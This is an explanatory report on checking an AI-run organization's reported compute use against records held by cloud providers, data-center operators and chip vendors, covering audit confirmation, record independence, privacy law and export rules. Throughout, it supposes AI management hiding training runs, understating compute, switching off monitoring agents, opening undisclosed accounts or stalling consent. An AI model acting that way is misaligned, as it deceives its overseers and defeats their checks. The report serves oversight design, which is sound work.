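# Using cloud and chip-vendor records to check an AI-run organization's reported compute use

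## Why compute providers could check an AI-run organization's reports

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions and write most reports, the internal ones as well as those for regulators, investors and the public. One thing it may have to report is its use of compute, meaning the amount of computation it performs. The basic unit is the operation: a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Training a large AI model, or serving one to many users, takes so many operations that the work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An outsider can rarely count operations directly, so the usual stand-in is the accelerator-hour: one accelerator available, or running, for one hour. (Available and running can differ a lot, so it matters which of the two a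 figure counts.)

Outsiders want to know how much compute an AI-run organization uses because compute is a rough guide to what an AI developer can build. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and notes that more computation typically means a more capable model. A government might therefore require developers to report every training run above some number of operations, or an organization might promise to run existing models and train no new ones. In both cases, someone has to check that the organization's account of its compute use is accurate.

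Compute providers could check an AI-run organization's own statement of how much compute it used and for what. Oversight of advanced AI already relies on such statements, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that they may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. That warning was about companies run by people, and the problem gets worse when AI systems are in charge.

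Suppose a checker doubts a reported figure of two million accelerator-hours and asks for the job schedule, the cost ledger and the minutes of the budget meeting. In a human-run company, different people write those documents, so a false figure has to get past an engineer, an accountant and whoever took the minutes, any of whom might object or call a journalist. In an AI-run organization, a single model, or several copies of it, may have written all three. The documents can then agree perfectly even if the model has the figure wrong or is hiding something. Their agreement rules out little beyond some clumsy errors, and a fourth document from the same source would add very little. A record that the organization did not write and cannot edit would be stronger evidence.

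### Three ways to get compute

Whether such a record exists depends on how the organization gets its accelerators.

- It can rent them from a compute provider, also called a cloud provider: a company that owns or operates the machines and lets customers use them remotely. The provider has to know which machines each customer has and for how long, or it could not send a bill.
- It can buy its own accelerators and place them in someone else's building. The data-center operator supplies space, power and cooling. It can meter the electricity, but it usually has no business reason to know what the chips compute.
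- It can own the whole site, chips and building together. Then nobody bills it for computation, and the outside traces shrink to things like the chip seller's sales records and the power company's meter.

Renting compute is common because large data centers are so expensive to build, though some leading AI companies run their own or have exclusive partnerships with the biggest cloud companies. Heim and colleagues define "compute provider" to include firms that use their data centers only for themselves, so that no firm can avoid a rule by labeling its usage internal. That definition makes sense for a regulator drafting obligations, but a narrower one that excludes these firms works better for a check that depends on an outsider's records, because a company's own data-center division is not an outsider.

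They also exclude requests sent to another company's ready-made model. In that case the customer rents no accelerators, and the computation runs on machines the model's vendor controls. An organization whose managers and clerks are AI systems might do a good share of its computing this way, so the gap could matter more here than for the model developers they were writing about.

### How auditors check cash

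Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem. A company may report that it has ten million euros in the bank. Its ledger and the bank statement in its files both show that amount, but the company wrote the ledger and could have altered the statement, so the auditor writes to the bank. This procedure, called confirmation, is useful mostly because the company controls neither the request nor the reply.

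The current US rule is *AS 2310* (2023), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor selects the items to confirm, picks a party who knows the facts, and sends the request to and receives the answer from that party directly. If that party sends its reply to anyone else, the auditor must ask for it again. The auditor treats the request as unanswered if no direct reply comes or if the only reply is spoken. The auditor may use an electronic go-between, but not one whose controls the client can override.

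An auditor confirming a client's bank balance can state the amount and ask the bank to agree, or leave it blank for the bank to fill in. According to the PCAOB standard, the blank form may give more reliable evidence, because the bank can't approve a stated figure without checking it, but it may also get fewer replies. Similarly, "How many accelerator-hours did you allocate to this customer in March?" is a better question for a compute provider than "Can you confirm 400,000?"

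The international standard, ISA 505, gives the auditor the same kind of control. In the version published by the Australian standard-setter AUASB, the auditor decides what to ask and whom, designs the request so that the answer comes directly to the auditor, and sends it. The accountancy body ICAEW explains in its guide to the standard that if a client refuses to let the request go out, the auditor has to find out why, look for other evidence and, if the refusal looks unreasonable, consider what it means for the audit opinion.

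ISA 505 does not itself specify when a confirmation is necessary. The US rule is firmer for cash, requiring the auditor either to confirm it or to get the evidence by directly accessing the outside party's information, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. In May 2026 the American Institute of CPAs approved a requirement to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist (Bramwell, *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*, 2026). The international board, the IAASB, is also revising ISA 505. It has scheduled its review of the draft for December 2026 and a public consultation for February 2027 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the final text is due in early 2028 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

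The German payments company Wirecard is the standard example of why it matters how evidence reaches an auditor. It collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion of its cash turned out probably never to have existed. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and the company instead of checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the money. An EY partner later testified that the rules allowed auditors to rely on trustees, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor*. A document that appears to come from a bank isn't enough either, since the head of BDO Unibank, a Philippine bank that had no relationship with Wirecard, told Fortune (2020) that a rogue employee had forged its officers'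 signatures.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A compute provider, like a bank, is a separate party with its own reasons to keep records. It needs them to bill customers, manage its machines and show that it delivered the service it promised, so the records exist whether or not anyone plans an audit. A checker can choose which provider to ask and get the answer directly from it. The AI-run organization's skill at writing consistent documents would not help it mislead the checker this way unless it can access the provider's systems or has leverage over the provider.

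A bank balance is an unusual record because it is also the customer's claim on the bank. If the balance is too low, the customer complains, and if it is too high, the bank may lose the difference, so both have a reason to get it right. A usage log only records an event, and if a line is missing, the computation still took place. Invoices fall between the two because they create a debt, so both sides look at them, but the debt may be for capacity that the customer reserved and never used.

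Banks also differ from compute providers in how they are supervised. American banks must by law identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity, and a unit of the US Treasury enforces those duties. Egan and Heim recount that regulators left the reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985 and few institutions complied, but that reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some of the trust that people place in banks as record-keepers therefore depends on penalties, and that trust took more than a decade to develop.

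Cloud providers mostly work without anything similar. In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty even to verify their customers' identities before selling them advanced AI compute (Egan and Heim, 2023). The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for foreign customers in January 2024, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as not enacted. A January 2026 draft bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require much the same. In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still described cloud access as something US export rules might one day cover. The proposed rule and the draft bill mainly concern who a foreign customer is and whether it trains large models, so a duty to keep accurate usage logs for an outside checker would go further.

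The likely lie also differs in direction, which may be the biggest problem with the analogy. A company that lies about its cash usually overstates it, and an auditor can expose a nonexistent account by asking the bank that supposedly holds it. An organization that wants to hide a training run will understate its compute, much as a company with a secret loan understates its debt. Confirmation can help with hidden debt too. The PCAOB standard lists debt among the uses of confirmation and suggests asking a bank about credit lines and guarantees as well as balances. A checker could likewise ask a provider for every account that the organization or its subsidiaries hold, but even a complete answer would not rule out an account with another provider that the organization never disclosed.

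### From knowing customers to checking them

A 2023 paper by Egan and Heim proposed giving compute providers a role in oversight through banking's "know your customer" rule, which requires a business to verify a client's identity before providing a service. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to apply the rule to customers whose total operations exceeded a threshold, initially set at about the number used to train models such as GPT-4. They thought the threshold was workable because providers charge for chips by the hour and can convert those hours into operations without looking at customers' code or data.

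Most of the scheme is about identity, but one part anticipates the later idea of checking reported compute use. Providers would collect a short statement of what the customer wanted the compute for, then watch for use that did not fit, such as signs of training from a customer that had declared it was only running a finished model. The two authors acknowledged that such statements are hard to verify in practice. They also expected that a developer might evade the checks by splitting a project across several cloud companies, as people split cash transactions to avoid the reports banks must file on those above $10,000 in a day. The authors suggested that providers share information to prevent this, though US antitrust law might restrict such sharing.

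In a footnote they also considered AI agents as customers, and asked for measures to ensure that whoever buys compute is a legitimate legal entity. A properly incorporated AI-run organization would easily pass that test. A checker who knows its name and owners knows whom to ask about, but not yet whether its reports are true.

The fuller idea, with providers as a check on what customers report, comes from Heim and colleagues in 2024. They gave compute providers four roles:

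- Securing: protecting the customer's models and data from theft, with guards and locks as well as software.
- Record keeping: collecting and storing high-level information on who used how much.
- Verifying: actively checking a customer's identity, the kind of work it runs, and its claims about the amount.
- Enforcing: limiting or cutting off access when a customer breaks the rules.

The most important distinction for checking a self-report is between keeping records and verification, which means testing a claim against those records. Record keeping needs no active processing, providers already do much of it, and the paper rates it "highly feasible." In the paper's example of verification, a developer says it used its compute to train several small models rather than one large model that would fall under stricter rules. The provider compares that account with the actual usage and flags any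 mismatch. The paper considers it feasible to estimate the amount of compute in large jobs, and likely feasible to tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model. Providers could not determine details such as which data went into a model without seeing the customer's code or data. The paper presents all this as a concept for debate, not a finished policy.

In that illustration, the provider makes the comparison. In bank confirmation, the bank keeps the record and answers the question, while an auditor who works for neither the bank nor the client's managers makes the judgment. That division seems better suited to an AI-run organization, because the provider earns its money from the customer it would be judging. The provider would also have less to do, since it would only have to keep good records and hand over the relevant ones. Avellar and Grunewald include a similar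 method for enforcing US export controls, called compute provisioning audits, which check how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers. They rate the method as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. Independent auditors could do such work with accreditation from the US agency that enforces export controls, but no accreditation system exists yet.

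## Choosing which records to ask for

Asking a compute provider for particular records works better than asking for everything it holds on a customer. A request for everything will probably start an argument about confidentiality, and may produce a lot of data without the useful parts. For each record, the checker needs to know what event creates it, how much detail it holds, how long the holder keeps it, and whether the organization could have altered it or prevented its creation. The last question matters more for an AI-run organization, because its AI systems may administer the machines whose activity the checker wants to measure.

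### What cloud providers hold

When a customer opens an account, the provider records a name, a billing address and payment details. It later logs the IP address, device and time of each sign-in. The customer supplies much of this information, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake a lot of it. These records are still worth having, mostly because they help the checker find every account that the organization owns or pays for.

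The allocation log records which machines the provider assigned to which customer, and when each was assigned and returned. The provider bases the invoice on the same events and the contract terms, and the invoice can be much less detailed. Providers bill on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, but reserved machines in days to months. A customer that reserves 1,000 accelerators for March may get a single line on its invoice, whether it used them all month or for one weekend. The allocation log may not show which happened either, since a reserved machine can count as assigned while it sits idle, but it should at least list the individual machines. The checker should ask for both records, because the invoice is the one the customer has a reason to check.

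It is harder to find out how a provider turns machine use into a line on a bill. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider in 2024 published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. They argue that every provider must have internal systems that record this accurately. This seems plausible but is an inference, so a checker should ask the provider to explain, step by step, how it produced a few sample lines. If the provider supports FOCUS, an open format for cloud bills, the checker can ask for the data in that format, which makes it easier to add up bills from several providers.

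Administrative logs record commands such as starting, resizing or deleting a machine, along with the account that gave each command. In an AI-run organization, that account may belong to an AI agent, and the log won't show who or what was using it. These logs are most useful for finding out when somebody changed a setting, for example to turn off a monitoring tool. Customers can often export the logs and detailed usage data to their own storage. A checker should ask for the provider's copy, because the customer may be able to edit the exported one.

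The provider also takes readings that don't depend on any particular command. It meters the data that enters and leaves a cluster (a group of linked machines that can work on one job) and sometimes bills for it. Inside the cluster, it watches the links between machines for faults. For example, NVIDIA's central management software for InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPUs, collects readings in real time and keeps different customers' traffic apart. The provider also knows the network's layout, so it can tell which machines could have worked on the same job.

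Power and utilization readings come closest to measuring the actual computation. Utilization is the share of a machine's maximum possible operations that it actually performed. These readings exist only if somebody collects them, and the interval between them varies. In their design for compute audits, Avellar and Grunewald always ask for allocation logs and billing or usage records, but they ask for utilization and power draw only "where available."

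Outsiders know least about how long providers keep their records. Heim and colleagues report that providers keep records for as long as regulations or business purposes require, with different policies for different kinds of data, so a checker has no specific period to plan around. Providers probably keep invoices longest, because the law requires companies to keep financial records. Second-by-second readings are bulky and quickly lose their value for maintenance, so a provider has good reasons to average or delete them. A checker who waits for the organization's annual report may find that the readings from January are gone. It makes sense to ask the provider for its retention schedule first and, before the reporting period starts, to ask it to preserve the relevant records.

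### How easily a customer can interfere

Heim and colleagues sort what providers can see into five categories and judge, for each, how far a customer could get around it.

| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Fake much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Almost nothing: altering it is very hard or impossible |
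| Cluster-level readings | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Change how a job runs in order to disguise it, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine-level readings | Accelerator utilization, memory traffic | Some do | The same |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No, by design | Nothing to interfere with, since there is no record |

A customer can mislead a checker by falsifying a record, for example by giving a false name, or by disguising a job. If it makes a training run pause at odd intervals to look like something else, the power reading is still correct, but a checker could misinterpret it. Disguise matters less when the checker only wants to know how much compute the organization used, because the customer still has to occupy the accelerators and the provider still bills for them. It is a serious problem when the checker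 wants to know what the compute was for.

The evidence behind the table is fairly thin. The team interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A privacy policy describes what a company may collect, which is often more than it keeps in a form it could hand over.

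More recent papers agree with the table but mostly haven't retested it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates provider metadata and billing records as usable now, but adds that each provider's records cover only its own services and miss machines that an organization runs itself. Ansari takes the "highly feasible" rating for this data from Heim and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald refer readers to the same paper for their accounting method, so the three papers shouldn't count as three separate checks.

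The row on machine-level readings is the most likely to have changed. In 2024, providers could collect these readings with existing tools, but only some did. Since then, the largest chip vendor has begun offering a free service that collects them.

### What data-center operators hold

An organization that keeps its own chips in someone else's data center has no cloud provider. The data-center operator measures the chips' electricity use, cools them and controls physical access to them, though it may know nothing about the jobs they run.

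Power meters run continuously. Ansari notes that facilities already meter their power, though a figure for a whole building is of little use if several tenants share it. The checker should ask for readings from the circuits that feed the organization's racks, at the shortest interval the operator keeps. Cooling records give a rough second measurement of power use, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The organization can't edit readings from a meter on the operator's side, though it can affect them by running pointless work or spreading a job over more hours.

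Governments also collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues cite EU rules that require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance, including installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. Those reports cover a whole site rather than a single tenant, but the checker can use them to find a total that the tenants' combined figures shouldn't exceed.

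Access records can matter more with an AI-run organization than with an ordinary one, because AI systems can rewrite a ledger but for now mostly need people to carry servers into a building. The building operator's staff may record each visit for security, in a badge entry, camera recording or delivery note. These records don't measure computation, but they can show that a truckload of equipment arrived in a month when the organization reported no new hardware.

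### What chip vendors hold

A chip vendor makes a record when it sells a chip, ships it, repairs it or answers a support request. Sales records include purchase orders, invoices, shipping documents and serial numbers. For exports, they may also include a statement from the buyer about what the chips are for. Because the buyer writes that statement, it is another self-report, even though the vendor holds it.

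The vendor's own sales list may not identify the final owner. Avellar and Grunewald say that some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, who usually sell to many scattered resellers. To find out how many accelerators an organization owns, a checker may have to follow serial numbers through several companies. US exporters also file shipment details electronically with the government, which enforcement agencies can see but the public can't. Those filings show the total shipped across the border over time but not what is in a building today, and US export rules don't generally require anyone to keep inventory logs that would. The exception is data centers approved under a special licensing program, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

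Warranty and support records are more recent than sales records, but they cover few chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an organization with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 45 a year. A warranty claim for a chip that the organization never reported owning is strong evidence of a false report, but the absence of such claims is only weak evidence that the report is accurate.

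A serial number is reliable only if its label belongs to the equipment it is on. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and staging non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and, ideally, verifying a powered-on chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

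### NVIDIA's fleet-management software

Since 2026 a chip vendor may also hold readings of how customers use its chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a monitoring service that it described as opt-in and customer-installed, and it said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free for owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs and for cloud tenants, so the cloud provider or the AI-run organization itself could install it.

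The customer installs a small program, called an agent (not an AI agent), on each machine. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and errors, along with the machine's processor, disk and network use. It sends this data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the customer sees it on a dashboard. The agent is read-only, and its source code is public, so a checker can find out exactly what it collects.

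The software also runs a daily integrity check. According to NVIDIA, the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check works on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips. A pass is good evidence that a real, unmodified GPU is present. However, NVIDIA describes no similar signature on the utilization readings, which are the readings that someone checking compute use would want.

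Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can easily switch off the agent. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide gives commands to stop the service, disable individual parts of it, or "unenroll" the machine, which deletes its credentials and ends the reporting. The customer also sets the labels that identify each machine's location. NVIDIA's *Settings* page gives a default retention period of 365 days for the dashboard, which the customer can change, and lets the customer mute alerts across the whole fleet. In an AI-run organization, the administrator with these powers may well be one of the AI systems under examination.

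Even so, a checker may be able to get records through the service. According to NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*, a customer's administrator can invite another organization to see the data, with a "viewer" role for outsiders who aren't the customer's cloud provider. The customer can also download an inventory report as a spreadsheet, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The viewer role is the better option for a checker, because the customer could edit a spreadsheet before handing it over. Even with viewer access, the customer could still have stopped the agent that collects the data.

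NVIDIA presents the sharing feature mainly as a way for customers to show readings to their cloud provider so that the provider can help with debugging. This suggests that some providers can't see detailed readings from the machines they rent out unless the customer agrees, which fits the "some do" in the table above.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its otherwise optional Fleet Intelligence service, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to a report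 covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

NVIDIA's tracking requirement aims to catch smuggled chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system estimates a chip's location from the server's readings and communication delays. Voltgrid News, citing the research center CSET, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is often enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city, let alone two customers in the same building. The requirement could still help with compute checks indirectly. If a neocloud has to run the tracking agent on all its machines, NVIDIA can ask about any machine that goes silent, which would not be a warning sign under a voluntary scheme.

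### Ranking the records by independence

A record's reliability depends more on where it was made and who could have changed it at that point than on whether an outside company holds it. A buyer's end-use statement is as weak in NVIDIA's files as in the buyer's own, because the buyer wrote it.

The strongest records come from equipment that the organization doesn't control. These include the provider's allocation log, the invoices based on it, the counters on network switches, the operator's power meters and door logs, and the seller's shipping records. The organization can influence some of these records by behaving differently, but it could alter the records themselves only by breaking into another company's systems or getting help from someone there.

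Readings taken on the rented machines are weaker, to a degree that depends on the setup. If the provider takes them with software that runs underneath the customer's operating system, the customer may be unable to tamper with it. If the customer rents the whole bare machine with administrator rights, the customer can shut off any monitoring program on it. Counters inside the chip don't fully solve this. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations and memory accesses, but that software can reach those counters, which NVIDIA designed for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest against a determined opponent of three designs for measuring computation on the chip.

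Records that the organization configures should rank lowest, regardless of who stores them. They include exported usage reports, location labels, declared purposes and Fleet Intelligence data from machines that the organization enrolled itself. A checker can use these records to understand what the organization says about its compute use, but not to confirm it.

The more independent records are also less detailed. An invoice can show that the organization had 4,000 accelerators for a month, but only the less independent readings show how heavily they were used. A sensible checker uses the independent records to establish the number of accelerators and hours, then asks for readings covering all of them. If readings arrive for only 3,000 of the 4,000, the checker knows to investigate the other 1,000.

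A minimum request would contain the following items. The first six go to the compute provider. The seventh and eighth are for hardware the organization owns, and the last goes to every record-holder.

| What to ask for | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All accounts held or paid for by the organization and its subsidiaries | Whose use should the checker add up? |
| Invoices, with the contract terms behind them | What did the organization pay for, and had it reserved the capacity or used it on demand? |
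| Allocation log, with chip types and start and end times | How many accelerator-hours were available? |
| Network layout and traffic totals at the edge of the cluster | Which machines could have shared a job, and did machines elsewhere take part? |
| Power and utilization readings, with a note on how the provider collected them | Were the accelerators running or idle? |
| The provider's own copy of the administrative log | Did anyone change or switch off the monitoring, and when? |
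| The data-center operator's power readings by circuit, plus delivery and access records | Is there equipment on the site that the organization left out? |
| Sales, shipping and warranty records by serial number | How many accelerators should the organization have? |
| Retention schedule, and a list of known gaps | Did a missing record expire normally, or did it never exist? |

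## Getting access to confidential records

The minimum request covers no code, training data or model weights, but most of the records it does cover are still confidential. A compute provider that gave a customer's allocation log to anyone who asked would lose customers and might break the law. The checker therefore needs either the customer's permission or a legal power to demand the records.

### Why the records are confidential

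Cloud contracts typically require each side to keep the other's information secret unless the other agrees to its release or the law requires disclosure. A customer can let a checker see its own usage history, but a checker who also wants the provider's secrets, such as the layout of its network, needs the provider's agreement.

Usage history is sensitive because rivals could learn from it. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 accelerators all winter, 16,000 from March 1 to May 29, and then 2,000 again. Anyone who sees the log can guess that the developer trained a large model in the spring, with up to 35 million accelerator-hours, and may release it soon. The same concern arises in model audits, where auditors keep asking for more access and companies keep resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

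Providers also promise not to look inside their customers' workloads. The checks that Heim and colleagues consider feasible don't require looking inside, but the promise is an obstacle to answering more detailed questions, such as whether a job included a particular safety test.

### What US privacy law allows

The main federal law here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats the contents of communications differently from other records about a customer. Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a company that provides a "remote computing service" to the public may not knowingly give a customer's non-content records to a governmental entity unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. By contrast, the Act lets providers disclose non-content records to private recipients, according to *Privacy*, a legal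 guide from the digital-rights group EFF.

| Who receives the records | With the customer's consent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A private auditor, investor or insurer | Allowed | The Act allows it, but the provider's contract probably doesn't |
| A US federal, state or local agency | Allowed | Barred, with exceptions such as emergencies and legal process |

The Act probably covers compute billing. It defines a remote computing service as offering the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system, and renting out accelerators by the hour fits that definition. Invoices and allocation logs also look like records "pertaining to" a customer. However, a provider that serves only its parent company may not be serving "the public." The Act probably doesn't restrict a chip vendor's sales records, or the meter readings of a data-center operator that supplies only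 power and cooling, because neither company does any processing for the customer. This is a reading of the text, and the best-known court cases are about email and social media accounts, so a provider's lawyers may be more cautious.

Without consent, a US agency needs legal process to get a customer's records. A subpoena is enough for basic facts, such as the customer's name, the times and lengths of its sessions, the type of service and the means of payment. For other records the agency generally needs a warrant or a court order, and the order requires specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. That works for the police, but a regulator checking a routine quarterly report would struggle to get detailed utilization readings this way.

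If a private auditor is working for a regulator and the provider knows that the auditor will pass the records on, a court might treat sharing them with the auditor as disclosure to the government. The customer's consent should therefore name the agency as well as the auditor.

### What EU law adds

The main constraint in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies may use and share personal data. A company's total accelerator-hours mostly fall outside it, but sign-in and administrative logs may contain employees' names and IP addresses. The provider needs a legal basis for sharing such data and should remove any personal details the checker doesn't need. This may be easier with an AI-run organization, because if AI agents hold most of the accounts, most log entries won't identify a person.

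A US agency faces another obstacle if the records are in Europe. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with EU law. The agency would probably have a better chance of getting the records with the customer's consent than with an order from an American court.

### Consent through a standing instruction

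Consent is the simplest way to get the records, and in the US it allows disclosure to both private and government recipients. But if the checker asks for it only after becoming suspicious, the organization's AI management can refuse, stall or agree to release only a few harmless invoices. The human owners should therefore give consent when the organization opens its account.

They could do this with a standing instruction to the provider, with terms like these:

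- Human owners or directors sign it, backed by a board resolution. The Act requires the consent of the customer, which is the organization itself, so the signers must have authority to act for it.
- It lists the records and covers every account that the organization or its subsidiaries hold with that provider, including future ones.
- It names the checker and any government agency that may receive the records, and tells the provider to send them directly.
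- Only the owners can withdraw it. The provider confirms any withdrawal with them in person or by phone, using contact details from the original signing, because the AI management may control the company's email.
- The provider gives the checker 30 days' notice of a withdrawal and preserves the existing records in the meantime.

Preventing management from revoking the instruction is legally tricky, because a customer that gives permission can normally take it back, and the managers usually speak for the customer. Lenders have solved a similar problem with bank accounts. In a US deposit account control agreement, the borrower, the bank and the lender all sign, and the bank promises to follow the lender's instructions about the account without asking the borrower again. The borrower can't cancel that promise alone, since the bank made it to the lender as well. The organization, its compute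 provider and the checker could sign a similar agreement about records. The provider would probably agree only if the customer were large or a regulator insisted.

The instruction only covers accounts at providers that have signed it. An AI management that wanted to hide a training run could open an account elsewhere. The owners can make this harder by forbidding payments to any compute provider that hasn't signed, and by having someone outside the management check the bank statements for such payments. This wouldn't catch compute that another company paid for.

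### Terms set by investors, insurers or regulators

Owners may not bother with a standing instruction, or may not want one, but someone with leverage over them can require it. An investor can make access to provider records a condition of investing, and a lender can write the loan so that withdrawing consent counts as a default. An insurer that covers harm from the organization's AI systems can refuse to pay claims if the organization blocked a check.

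These terms bind the organization but not the provider, which never signed them. An investor with a shareholder agreement still needs the organization's consent to see its records at a cloud company. Contract terms therefore work best when they require the organization to sign a standing instruction and keep it in force. The penalties for breaking these terms are mostly financial, so an organization may accept them if it has plenty of cash or expects to gain more from a secret project than it would lose.

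A regulator can use the same method by attaching conditions to something the organization needs. The US government already does this with chips. A January 2026 notice on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) lists conditions for a license, including that the recipient screen its users to prevent unauthorized remote access. An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States. Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, could make verification a condition of export. A similar condition could require chip buyers to let an auditor see how much capacity they supply to each customer, but it would apply only to companies that need a license.

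### What the law compels in December 2026

No US law in the table below gives an outside checker a general right to see a provider's records of a customer's compute use.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Made developers report large training runs and owners report large computing clusters | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
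| Cloud customer-identification rule | Would make US clouds verify foreign customers and report large training runs by them | Proposed in January 2024, not enacted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026, still before Congress in late July |
| BIS remote-access rule | Requires a license for chips in data centers that supply a lot of compute to Chinese and certain other companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |
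| Cloud Security Act | Would let clouds voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location | Introduced in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of general-purpose models document training compute and notify the European Commission above a threshold | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
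| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Would create a federal regulator for advanced AI | Proposals, none of them law |

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a general US duty to report compute. It set an initial reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, but the reports still came from the developers and cluster owners themselves. The order also told the Commerce Department to draft duties for cloud companies, which led to the 2024 proposal on foreign customers. It would require American clouds and their foreign resellers to check customers' identities, keep records and report to the government, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also has provisions on compliance assessments. The proposal would not cover an American AI-run organization using an American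 cloud.

The biggest recent change is in export controls. From 2009, the Commerce Department held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals, including the power to issue licenses and impose penalties. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). As of July 30, it was still moving through Congress, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

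BIS then issued its own rule without waiting for the bill. The rule applies when a data center, or several linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will be used this way. The unit combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

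To comply with this rule, a provider has to know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much capacity it supplies them across linked sites. A checker wants the same two facts. Under BIS guidance, companies also can't protect themselves by avoiding relevant information, according to Avellar and Grunewald. However, the rule covers capacity rather than actual use, and applies only to companies from certain countries. It could make some providers better at totaling a customer's compute, but it doesn't give an outside checker access to the total.

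The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can tell an agency without consent, may be one reason to want such a law. The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips, which is useful for finding undeclared hardware but not for measuring rented compute.

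The EU has the firmest reporting duty, but it also relies on self-reporting. Developers of general-purpose AI models must record their training compute and notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. The AI Act does not require a developer's cloud provider to confirm the number.

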